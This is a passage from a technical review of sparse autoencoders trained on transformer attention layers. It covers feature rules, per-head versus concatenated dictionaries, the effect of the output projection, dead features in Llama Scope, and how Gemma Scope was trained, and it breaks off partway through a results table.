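The simplest type is a skip-gram rule, in which a feature becomes active when the query feature is present at the current token and the key feature is present at the same or an earlier token. For example, one feature in head 0.0 is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. "If" has the feature's highest value score, 0.139, and its strongest query is "then", with an attention score of 0.132. Some features need more rules. One that is active in texts about cars has rules linking "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" to words such as "cruise" and "sober".

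An absence rule describes what keeps a feature inactive. Another feature in head 0.0 is active at the "com" of a web address, after "://", unless "twitter" is also present. "Twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is almost zero (−0.007), so it suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". For example, if "://" normally gets 0.6 of the attention, it might contribute 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the feature. If "twitter" reduces that share to 0.2, the contribution falls to 0.4, which may be too little to activate the feature. Someone who read only the activating texts could easily conclude that the feature responds to all web addresses.

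Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. One feature in head 0.10 tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head can't count by giving every copy a fixed weight. It can instead count by splitting its attention between the copies and a fixed token, such as the first one in the text. If each copy of "games" gets the same attention score as that token, one copy receives 1/2 of the attention, two copies together receive 2/3, and three receive 3/4. Friedman and colleagues give only a few examples of counting in GPT-2 Small.

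### How well the rules predict activations

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs of key and query features. For each feature of a head, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and then, for each key feature, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient that estimates each pair's effect on a small set of texts. A list of skip-gram rules predicts that the feature is active if the text matches at least one rule.

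They tested 100 random features per head. For each feature, half of the test examples were those that activated it most, and the other half were random examples where it was inactive. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. They plot precision (the share of predicted activations that are real), recall (the share of real activations that are predicted) and the F1 score, which combines the two, but don't state exact values. Ranking by gradient gave higher recall with fewer rules but lower precision. Features in later layers needed more rules and were still harder to predict.

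The test is fairly easy. A rule that always predicted "active" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 score of 0.67. Random negative examples rarely resemble the positive ones, so making a rule too broad lowers its score little, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. They also set the precision to 1 when a list predicts no activations, which can inflate the scores of short lists. Because the positive examples are the strongest ones, the test shows little about weak activations.

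The paper's estimates of how many features have absence rules range from over a quarter in the abstract to a majority in the results section. The criterion is lenient. A feature qualifies if its strongest pair has a distractor, meaning another key feature with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. With 24,576 candidates, a distractor may often exist by chance.

Of the texts that contained a skip-gram pattern, 5% to 25% also contained its distractor, and the feature was less active in those texts on average. For features in the first layer, the team also added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of activating texts. Activation fell as they added more copies. But any added word takes up some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would be needed to tell how much of the drop is due to the distractor.

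The rules are easiest to read in the first layer, where input features correspond to tokens. In later layers, the input features need explanations of their own. Tracing them back to tokens with the same kind of rule means ignoring the MLPs in between.

### One feature shared by two heads

Suppose two heads in a layer each write half of a signal that the current sentence is a question. The number of features needed to describe it depends on how the dictionaries are set up:

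| Dictionary | Features needed | Active units when the signal is present |
|---|---|---|
| One per head, on z | 2 | 2 |
| One shared across heads, on per-head results | 1 if both heads write in the same direction, otherwise 2 | 2 |
| One per layer, on z_cat | 1 | 1 |

With a separate dictionary for each head, a signal that all 12 heads contribute to would take 12 features. A shared dictionary can use one feature for that signal, but it processes each head's vector separately, so the feature activates once for each contributing head.

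Splitting the signal also makes it harder to detect. If each of two heads contributes a vector of length 0.5, the per-head features have activations of 0.5 each, while the z_cat feature has an activation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.6 for each SAE, the per-head SAEs would miss the signal, but the z_cat SAE would detect it.

The z_cat feature does worse when the heads act separately, because its decoder direction fixes their contributions at a ratio of one to one. If only the first head writes its half, the closest reconstruction with this feature assigns 0.25 to each head, even though the second wrote nothing, and leaves half of the vector's squared length unexplained. A per-head dictionary could reconstruct this case exactly with one active feature. This difference could matter for the "Which" feature in GELU-2L, because its heads attend differently when the word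 occurs twice.

Per-head dictionaries also have fewer weights. Twelve dictionaries of 2,048 features have 24,576 features per layer, the same as most of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries that Kissane and colleagues trained. But each feature covers 64 numbers instead of 768, so the encoder and decoder matrices for a layer have about 3 million weights in total instead of 38 million. The drawback is that every head gets the same number of features, even if some need more than others, whereas a z_cat dictionary can divide its features unevenly among the heads.

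A z_cat dictionary can represent features that span several heads, which a per-head dictionary can't, and it can also represent any single-head feature by setting the other heads' segments to zero. Restricting each feature to one head may make dictionaries less sparse in real models. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found in *Progress on Attention* that this restriction usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error, though they used a different kind of sparse network.

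The rules could still be useful for some z_cat features. The "board" feature, for example, depends almost entirely on head 1.6, so one could apply the same analysis to that head's segment of the encoder direction. Friedman and colleagues leave the problem of features that combine several heads for future work.

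## Before or after the output projection

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on z_cat but expected an SAE on the attention layer output, W_O z_cat, to find the same features, because W_O is linear. They didn't test this, and algebraically it holds only under special conditions.

### What the projection preserves

Suppose an SAE writes z_cat as a sum of features plus an offset b and an error e:

z_cat = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + e

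Multiplying both sides by W_O gives

W_O z_cat = Σ_i f_i (W_O d_i) + W_O b + W_O e

Any dictionary for z_cat therefore has a counterpart for the layer output, with decoder directions W_O d_i. The same features are active on the same tokens, so L0 stays the same. If W_O is invertible, dictionaries for the layer output can also be converted to dictionaries for z_cat, and each encoder direction on one side has a counterpart on the other that gives the same dot product with the activations.

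The same decompositions are possible before and after the output projection, W_O. But training picks the one with the lowest loss it can reach, and the loss depends on vector lengths, which W_O changes.

### Two different losses

An SAE on z_cat minimises ‖e‖². An SAE on the layer output minimises ‖W_O e‖². To see how these can disagree, take a z_cat with only two numbers and a projection W_O = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1. Compare two imperfect dictionaries, one that typically makes the error (0.1, 0) and one that typically makes the error (0, 1):

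| Error in z_cat | ‖e‖² | Error after W_O | ‖W_O e‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.01 |

Before the projection, the first dictionary is better by a factor of 100. After it, the second is better by the same factor.

The projection also changes the sparsity penalty. On z_cat, a feature that points along the first coordinate with an activation of 1 adds λ to the loss. After the projection, the same contribution is 10 units long, so a decoder direction of length 1 needs an activation of 10, which adds 10λ. A feature along the second coordinate adds only 0.1λ. SAEs that penalise the number of active features instead of the size of their activations avoid this change. A TopK SAE is still affected, because it keeps the largest activations and the projection can change which ones are largest.

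The losses before and after the output projection agree, up to a constant factor, only if W_O stretches all directions equally. Otherwise, the loss after the projection is closer to what matters for the model, since later layers receive only W_O z_cat. An SAE trained on z_cat may use features to represent variation that W_O almost removes. An SAE could also take z_cat as input but have its error measured after W_O. This would keep a decoder slice for each head and measure errors as they appear in the residual stream.

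*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) compares SAEs trained on ordinary activations with SAEs trained on whitened ones. Like the output projection, whitening is a linear map. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to the same variance. Whitening is invertible, so it removes no information, yet it improved feature quality on the SAEBench tests. This is evidence that SAEs can learn different features before and after a linear map, even when the map is invertible.

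Whitening would also make the 2024 expectation come true. If W_O is invertible, whitening both z_cat and W_O z_cat gives results that differ only by a rotation. Rotations preserve lengths, so the two SAEs would have the same loss and should learn the same features, apart from the randomness of training. Without whitening, the difference between the dictionaries depends on how unevenly W_O stretches the directions in which z_cat varies.

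### Attributing a feature to heads after the projection

DFA by head works equally well on both sides. An encoder direction w for the layer output gives

w · W_O z_cat = w · W_O^1 z_1 + w · W_O^2 z_2 + … + w · W_O^H z_H

with one exact term per head. Suppose there are two heads whose outputs are single numbers, z_1 = 1 and z_2 = 3. Let W_O^1 = (2, 0) and W_O^2 = (1, 1), so that the heads write (2, 0) and (3, 3) to the stream. For a feature with w = (0.6, 0.8), head 1 contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and head 2 contributes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2. The total is 5.4, the same as the dot product of w with the summed output (5, 3). Since each z_k is a weighted sum of value vectors, one can go on to split each head's share among the source tokens, as on z_cat.

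Each term also equals ((W_O^k)ᵀ w) · z_k, so combining the encoder with the model's W_O still gives a slice for each head, which can be computed without any text. These slices show how sensitive a feature is to each head, but not how strongly each head writes the feature, which Kissane and colleagues measure from the decoder.

The output projection makes it harder to attribute an SAE's decoder directions to individual heads. If the SAE is trained on z_cat, the concatenated head outputs before the projection, each decoder direction can be cut into one slice per head. After the projection, a decoder direction is a single vector in the residual stream, so attributing it to heads requires working out which head outputs would produce it. If W_O has an inverse, there is exactly one solution, but it can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the decoder direction.

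Suppose again that W_O = diag(10, 0.1) and that each coordinate of z_cat belongs to one head. The decoder direction (1, 0) comes from the head outputs (0.1, 0), so head 1 gets 100% of the attribution. The direction (1, 0.1) is less than 6 degrees away, but it comes from (0.1, 1), so head 2 gets 91%. Two training runs could easily produce directions that far apart. This happens because W_O is ill-conditioned, meaning that it stretches some directions far more than others, and inverting such a matrix magnifies small differences.

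If two heads can write in the same direction, a feature's decoder direction may not show which head the feature came from. For example, if W_O^1 and W_O^2 both equal (1, 0), a decoder direction of (1, 0) could come from head 1, head 2 or any mixture of the two. Only DFA on actual text can show which was responsible.

With a z_cat dictionary, researchers can read off the head slices and also map each decoder direction into the residual stream by multiplying it by W_O. Kissane and colleagues used this mapping to find that the "board" feature promotes "board". A dictionary for the layer output gives the residual stream directions directly, but researchers can't reliably recover the head slices from it.

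### How a head's scale affects its attribution

The slices on z_cat also have a weakness, because z_k can change without affecting the model's predictions. Multiplying one head's W_V^k and any offset added to its values by 3, and dividing W_O^k by 3, triples the head's value vectors and z_k but leaves W_O^k z_k and every prediction unchanged. Any invertible 64 × 64 matrix can replace the factor 3, as long as W_O^k absorbs its inverse. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes the corresponding freedom for queries and keys, which can be transformed in opposite ways without changing the attention scores.

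In the earlier example, a feature with decoder slices of lengths 0.6 and 0.8 had a weight-based attribution of 43% to head 1 and 57% to head 2. After head 1's values triple, the equivalent slices have lengths 1.8 and 0.8, and the attribution becomes 69% and 31%. The model behaves exactly as before, but the feature now appears to come mainly from head 1 instead of head 2.

Measuring each slice after its own block of the projection removes the problem:

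h′_k = ‖W_O^k d_k‖ / (‖W_O^1 d_1‖ + … + ‖W_O^H d_H‖)

Suppose W_O^1 doubles the length of the first slice and W_O^2 leaves the second unchanged. The lengths after projection are 1.2 and 0.8, so head 1 gets 60% and head 2 gets 40%. Tripling head 1's values and dividing W_O^1 by three leaves head 1's projected length at 1.8 × 2/3 = 1.2. The corrected score can still give two heads large shares when they write almost opposite vectors that nearly cancel in the residual stream.

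DFA doesn't have this problem. When z_k triples, the equivalent encoder slice shrinks to a third, and their product is the same.

The effect on the published head survey is probably limited, because the survey ranked features within each head. Tripling a head's values raises its score for every feature but doesn't change their order. The order can change only if the other heads in the layer differ in scale. Fixed cut-offs are more sensitive to scale, such as the 60% attribution to head 1.6 that Kissane and colleagues used to select candidate induction features. However, their tests on actual text and removal of the head support the result without relying on the score.

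The scale of a head's output also affects the training of new SAEs. Suppose one head's output triples and its output projection weights shrink to a third. The same relative error in that head's part of z_cat then adds nine times as much to the squared-error loss, and a newly trained SAE would devote more of its features to that head. The layer output would stay the same, so an SAE trained on it would be unaffected.

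It is unclear how much this matters in real models. Many developers train with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. For a given head, that penalty is smallest when W_V^k and W_O^k have the same overall size, so it discourages extreme scales. But two matrices of equal overall size can still stretch individual directions very differently. Recomputing the attributions with the corrected formula would show how large the effect is in GPT-2 Small, and this needs no new training because the dictionaries are public.

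### When the head outputs don't match the model's width

In GPT-2 Small, W_O is square and may have an inverse. In the Gemma 2 models, it is not square. The combined head outputs of Gemma 2 2B have fewer dimensions than its residual stream (8 × 256 = 2,048, compared with 2,304), while those of Gemma 2 9B have more (16 × 256 = 4,096, compared with 3,584).

In the 2B model, the projection can preserve everything in z_cat, but the attention layer can write to at most 2,048 of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions. The input to an SAE on the layer output therefore never varies in at least 256 dimensions.

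In the 9B model, W_O must send at least 512 dimensions of z_cat to zero. An SAE on z_cat has to reconstruct any activity in those dimensions even though it has no effect on later layers. A feature that lies entirely within them could exist before the projection but would have no counterpart after it. Each possible decoder direction for the layer output also corresponds to infinitely many combinations of head outputs. SAEs trained before and after the projection in this model therefore can't be expected to learn identical features in general, even with whitening.

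Two other properties of Gemma 2 complicate the comparison. Pairs of heads share value vectors, so any rescaling has to apply to both heads in a pair. The normalisation after each sublayer divides by an amount that varies from token to token, so no single linear map connects z_cat to the vector that reaches the residual stream.

### How many dimensions attention layer outputs use

In practice, the difference between the losses depends on how unevenly a trained W_O stretches its input. The best evidence on this comes from Wang and colleagues' study of "dimensional collapse", which measured how many dimensions the attention layer output, the MLP output and the residual stream effectively use.

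They collected 10 million activation vectors from each site, subtracted the mean, and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. Each singular value σ_k is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is then

p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

If the activations vary equally in four directions, each p_k is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.6, although the activations still vary in all four directions. The measure uses standard deviations rather than variances, so it gives weak directions more weight than many other measures of dimensionality do.

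In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention layer output had an effective rank of about 2,523, or 62% of its 4,096 dimensions. Five samples gave almost identical values. In general, the paper reports effective ranks of about 60% of the full width for attention layer outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In about a quarter of its directions, the attention layer output varied at most 1% as much as in its strongest direction. MLP outputs and the residual stream had no directions this weak.

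Wang and colleagues also kept only the strongest directions at each site and measured how well the model still predicted text. Recovering over 99% of the loss caused by zeroing the activations took 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention layer output, 95.3% for the MLP output, and 96.9% for the residual stream. The residual stream needed far more dimensions than the attention layer output, even though recovering 99% is easier for the residual stream than for a single sublayer.

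"Low-rank" is relative here, since an attention layer output with an effective rank of 2,500 still spans many directions. The gap between sites also varies across models, as the paper's results for other middle layers show. The percentages below are each effective rank divided by the width of the residual stream.

| Model and text | Attention layer output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
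| GPT-2, mixed English text | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English text | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code from GitHub | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

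The attention layer output has a lower effective rank than the MLP output in all six rows, but a lower effective rank than the residual stream in only four. In the other two (Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-8B on code), the residual stream has the lowest effective rank of the three sites, so the paper's claim that attention outputs consistently have the lowest rank is too broad.

### The part W_O plays

The low rank could come from the head outputs or from the projection. To separate these, Wang and colleagues split the variance of the layer output along each direction into two factors: how much z_cat varies along the corresponding direction before the projection, and how much W_O stretches or shrinks that direction.

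The layer output largely follows the variation in z_cat along the strongest directions, while most of the decline along the weakest directions comes from W_O. The researchers conclude that W_O compresses z_cat further. This means z_cat should have a higher effective rank than the layer output. They say their plots of z_cat's effective rank for three models support this conclusion, but they don't state the values.

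In real models, W_O shrinks some directions of z_cat much more than others, so the two losses differ in practice. An SAE on z_cat has to reconstruct variation along the strongly shrunk directions at full size, while an SAE on the layer output can almost ignore it. The measurements don't show how many features this affects.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the compression comes from overlap between heads. The heads together can fill the residual stream only if they all write to separate dimensions, so any overlap reduces the total number of dimensions they cover. They offer this as an intuitive explanation in their February 2026 preprint, and state more firmly in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version that the low rank arises from this overlap.

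If they are right, the low rank and the difficulty of attributing decoder directions to heads have the same cause. When the output spaces of two heads overlap, either head could have written a residual stream direction that lies in the overlap.

### Dead features in Llama Scope

The low rank of attention outputs may also explain why so many features in attention dictionaries never activate. Most of the evidence comes from Llama Scope, a public suite of 256 SAEs and transcoders covering all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Its attention SAEs reconstruct the layer output after W_O. Wang and colleagues confirm this by contrasting them with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which use z_cat.

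Wang and colleagues counted the dead features in Llama Scope SAEs with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50. They found more dead features at sites with a low effective rank, which included the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers. The MLP results suggest that the number of dead features follows the effective rank rather than some other property of attention.

The researchers then trained SAEs of their own with other settings. The table shows the share of dead features in dictionaries of 32,768.

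| Site in Llama-3.1-8B | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Attention layer output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Attention layer output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
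| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The difference between the sites is large at every level of sparsity. Within a site, though, effective rank is a much weaker predictor of dead features. The three residual streams have nearly the same rank, yet at an L0 of 32 their shares of dead features range from 0.3% to 45.7%. At an L0 of 128, the attention output of layer 23 has more dead features than that of layer 15, despite its higher rank. Sparsity and dictionary size also have strong effects. In layer 15, at an L0 of 32, the share of dead attention features rose from 69% to 87% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features.

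The exact percentages also depend on training details. In another set of runs on the attention output of layer 15, the team found 37% dead features at an L0 of 60, compared with 54.7% at an L0 of 64 here.

### Starting the features where the activations vary

Wang and colleagues propose that the problem comes from starting SAE training with random feature directions. These directions are spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions, while the activations vary mostly within a smaller subspace. On average, a random direction has only 19% of its squared length inside any given 768-dimensional subspace. A feature that points mostly outside the activations' subspace responds weakly to every input. A TopK SAE keeps only the features with the largest activations, so this feature is never active and gets no gradient that could move it to a better direction.

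Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting point:

1. Collect a batch of activations, subtract the mean and compute the singular vectors.
2. Keep the strongest of them. The researchers kept 768 out of 4,096 in most experiments, and anything between 256 and 2,048 worked.
3. Project the random decoder directions onto the subspace that these vectors span.
4. Copy the decoder directions into the encoder, then train as usual.

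In layer 15, with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, this reduced the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4. AuxK, a common remedy, left 55 dead features. It adds a second loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

Thousands of additional live features improved reconstruction only slightly. The normalised squared error fell by about 5%, from 0.334 to 0.317, compared with 0.322 for AuxK. Delta loss fell from 0.0084 to 0.0078, compared with 0.0080 for AuxK. Over 15 random seeds, the advantage over AuxK was statistically clear but small.

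Fewer dead features also do not reliably indicate a better SAE. In layer 7, the new initialisation had lower error than AuxK, even though it left 5,308 dead features and AuxK left 98. Some of the features that AuxK revives seem to contribute little.

The researchers rated the interpretability of features sampled from both kinds of SAE, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. With the new initialisation, 31 of 50 features showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 of 50 without it. The new initialisation gives more live features, and they are about as interpretable as before, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference in interpretability.

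The largest SAEs in the study had about one million features, and ordinary training left 87% of them dead. At this size, the initialisation alone left more dead features than AuxK. Wang and colleagues combined the initialisation with SparseAdam, a variant of the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and continues to use them while a feature is inactive, which can cause badly sized updates. SparseAdam updates a feature's weights and averages only on steps when the feature is active. With both changes, less than 1% of the features were dead.

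The initialisation made little difference in the residual stream, where few features were dead to begin with. It also failed on attention outputs when training started with many active features and gradually reduced the number, because the feature directions drifted out of the active subspace during the early phase. Llama Scope used such a schedule, so adding the initialisation to its original recipe would probably have helped little. For these schedules, Wang and colleagues recommend training first on activations reduced to their main principal components and returning to the full space later.

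They describe the connection between low rank and dead features as a strong correlation whose cause is unresolved. The initialisation experiment adds some causal evidence, especially since the SAEs got worse when their features started in a random subspace of the same size. But the experiment changes where features begin, not the rank of the activations.

### Activation outliers as another cause

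Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many dead features to a different property of the activations. In some models, a few dimensions have a large value that is nearly the same on every token. The mean activation μ is then far from zero. A feature's pre-threshold activation splits into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

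The first part is constant and the second varies with the input. A feature never activates if its constant part is strongly negative, and always activates if it is strongly positive. In a TopK SAE, features with a moderately positive constant can also die, because the same few features with the largest constants are selected on every token.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of features that no input can push above zero at the start of training is

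Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 samples. With γ = 1, this share is practically zero. With γ = 5, it is about 20%, and with γ = 15, about 39%. It approaches 50% as γ grows, since about half of all random directions point away from the mean. Competition between features in a TopK SAE can raise the total much further, to over 99% with 8,192 features of which 64 may be active.

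The team tested the prediction on 454 combinations of models and layers, including language, image, protein and genome models. Its rank correlation with γ was 0.82 for features that never rise above zero and 0.89 for those that lose the TopK competition. Artificial activations with a controlled γ followed the same pattern, which is stronger causal evidence than the correlation alone.

An SAE can learn to subtract the mean, but this takes a very long time when the mean is large. At a γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after two million training steps, and AuxK didn't speed up the learning. Subtracting the mean at the start works much better. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, it left almost no features dead, compared with about 75% after ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK.

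The models with severe outliers were mostly protein and image models. Simon and colleagues trained a residual stream SAE without dead features on a middle layer of each language model they tried. They didn't study attention outputs, so their results don't directly test Wang and colleagues' explanation.

The two explanations are compatible, and Simon and colleagues treat low rank as a separate cause. Their most extreme case is the genome model Evo1, in which 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Centring left 73% of features dead at the start of training, while PCA whitening eliminated all dead features. They found centring insufficient when the effective rank was below about 2% of the width. Attention layer outputs in language models are far above that level. But the two papers may compute effective rank differently, so a cut-off from one can't be applied directly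 to the other.

Outliers may also contribute to the dead features in attention SAEs. Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean before measuring the effective rank, but they initialised all SAE offsets to zero, so a large mean could have affected the features. Their initialisation might have corrected this by accident. A dimension with a large, nearly constant value has little variance, so it would be mostly absent from the strongest singular vectors. Projecting the features onto those vectors would then remove most of their alignment with the mean. Measuring γ for attention layer outputs, and training on centred activations with and without the new initialisation, would show how much each cause contributes.

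Features can die even without low rank or outliers. *SynthSAEBench* reports that SAEs on artificial data had more dead features when the L0 was as low as 15, particularly Matryoshka SAEs, even with an auxiliary loss. It attributes the dead features to training that settles on poor solutions. This fits the strong effect of sparsity in the Llama results.

*Aligned Training* (2026) prevents most of these deaths by constraining the SAE's weights during training, without resetting features or adding a loss term. In tests on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, it reduced dead features to almost zero. About 20% of features were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features, a far smaller share than in the attention SAEs for Llama, so it is unclear whether the method would work at sites where more features die.

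### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained matched SAEs on both z_cat and W_O z_cat. Kissane and colleagues trained only on z_cat, and Wang and colleagues trained their attention SAEs only on the layer output. Comparing Llama Scope with Gemma Scope can't isolate the effect of the site, because the two suites also differ in language model and SAE type.

A matched test would compare SAEs trained before and after W_O, using the same model, layer, text, dictionary size and L0. One could multiply each z_cat decoder direction by W_O, look for a similar direction in the other dictionary, and check whether the two features are active on the same tokens. SAEs trained on the same site with different random seeds also differ, so the test would need several seeds per site to measure that baseline disagreement. Delta loss would be directly comparable, since a reconstruction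 of z_cat affects the rest of the model only through W_O.

This experiment could test a prediction from the work on low rank. If compression by W_O causes many of the dead features, an SAE on z_cat should have fewer of them than the matching SAE on the layer output. It would probably still have some, as the z_cat SAEs for GPT-2 Small do.

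## Gemma Scope: three sites compared on every layer

A fair comparison of sites needs SAEs trained in the same way on the same model. Two large suites from Google DeepMind come close to this. Lieberum and colleagues published Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models in 2024. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models.

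Earlier open releases for larger models had mostly covered the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues list residual stream SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but no attention SAEs for models of that size. GPT-2 Small had broader coverage, with attention SAEs from Kissane and colleagues and SAEs for every layer and sublayer from Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI.

### The three sites in Gemma

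Both suites use the same three sites in a layer:

- the concatenated head outputs z_cat, before W_O and the normalisation that follows it
- the MLP output, after its normalisation
- the residual stream after the MLP

For attention, both teams follow Kissane and colleagues and train one SAE on all the heads of a layer together.

The normalisation at the end of each Gemma 2 sublayer is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square (rms) of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The attention sublayer therefore adds this vector to the residual stream:

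g ⊙ (W_O z_cat) / rms(W_O z_cat)

Here g is the vector of gains and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The MLP SAEs reconstruct exactly what the MLP adds to the stream. The attention SAEs reconstruct a vector that the model then projects and normalises before adding it to the stream.

The normalisation therefore removes errors in overall size. Suppose W_O z_cat is (6, 8), which has an rms of 7.07. Ignoring the gains, the stream receives (0.85, 1.13). If an SAE makes z_cat 10% too small, the projection gives (5.4, 7.2), the rms falls to 6.36, and the stream still receives (0.85, 1.13). This error raises the attention SAE's FVU but not its delta loss. If an MLP SAE makes its vector 10% too small, the whole error reaches the stream. Delta loss therefore penalises reconstruction errors somewhat less in attention SAEs than in MLP SAEs in these models, though JumpReLU SAEs should shrink their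 reconstructions less than SAEs with the older sparsity penalty.

The normalisation also complicates the analysis of single features. A z_cat feature with decoder direction d always writes along g ⊙ (W_O d), so one can read its direction from the weights, but the strength of its effect depends on the rms of the layer's output. If the rms doubles from one token to the next, the same activation contributes half as much. Lieberum and colleagues point out in their code for loading the model that the gains and the division after a sublayer can't be merged into the weights.

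### Models, widths and sparsity

The table lists dictionary sizes in thousands (K) or millions (M) of features. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Language model | Attention and MLP SAEs | Residual stream SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16K and 66K on all 26 layers | the same, plus sizes from 33K to 524K on layer 12, and 1M on layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16K and 131K on all 42 layers | the same, plus sizes from 33K to 524K on layer 20, and 1M on layers 9, 20 and 31 |
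| Gemma 2 27B | none | 131K on layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | 16K and 262K on all layers, plus 66K on four layers | the same, plus 1M on the four layers |

The first suite contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues trained the 16K dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the 1M dictionaries on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. The project used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

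In both suites, only the residual stream has dictionaries with a million features. This could limit what researchers find in attention layers. Gemma's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens, so one induction feature per token would fill the largest attention SAEs, leaving no room for other kinds of features. It is unknown whether Gemma has that many induction features, but the lack of larger attention dictionaries is not evidence that attention needs fewer features.

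Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE with several values of the sparsity penalty λ and accepted whatever L0 resulted. McDougall and colleagues instead used a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the number of active features and a target, which makes it easier to compare sites at the same sparsity. Their targets were 10 and 100 for the SAEs that cover every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 for the larger selection on four layers.

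The second suite also covers more sites in models trained to follow instructions. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned 9B model's residual stream only. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took each pretrained model's SAEs at all three sites and trained them further on chat data.

The attention folder names in the new suite, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, can be misleading. The model page for the 4B version puts the attention SAEs in the folders `attn_out` and `attn_out_all`. These SAEs expect z_cat, whereas `hook_attn_out` in TransformerLens means the attention layer output after W_O. The folders `mlp_out` and `resid_post` match the names of the other two sites more closely, apart from the normalisation after the MLP.

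### Why DeepMind rescaled the activations

Both teams divided the activations at each site by a constant before training, so that their mean squared length was 1. Lieberum and colleagues explain that raw lengths differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the same sparsity penalty would have different effects without this scaling.

The Gemma Scope training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active features. If activations at one site are ten times as long as at another, the same relative error produces a squared error 100 times as large, but the count of active features stays the same. With the same λ, training would therefore produce an SAE with many more active features at the first site. Rescaling activations at both sites to the same average length lets the researchers reuse λ and other training settings.

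After training, the researchers multiply the SAE's thresholds and decoder offset by the constant and adjust its encoder offset to match. The SAE can then reconstruct ordinary activations at their original scale. Because the same constant applies to all of z_cat, heads with larger outputs still get more weight in the reconstruction error.

### Delta loss and FVU

Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At a given L0, the residual stream SAEs consistently had higher delta loss than the attention and MLP SAEs, while FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern for Gemma 3. Both teams measured these quantities on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

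Gemma Scope shows its results as curves, but DeepMind had already published exact losses for two older models. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on z_cat, MLP outputs and the residual stream of Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B. A Gated SAE applies the sparsity penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides which features are active, which keeps the penalty from shrinking activations, as the JumpReLU design also does.

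The table shows Gated SAEs with 131,072 features and similar L0. The fifth column gives the rise in the model's loss when zeros replace the activations.

| Model and layer | Site | L0 | Delta loss | Rise from zeroing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 20 | z_cat | 22.8 | 0.0035 | 0.030 | 88.2% |
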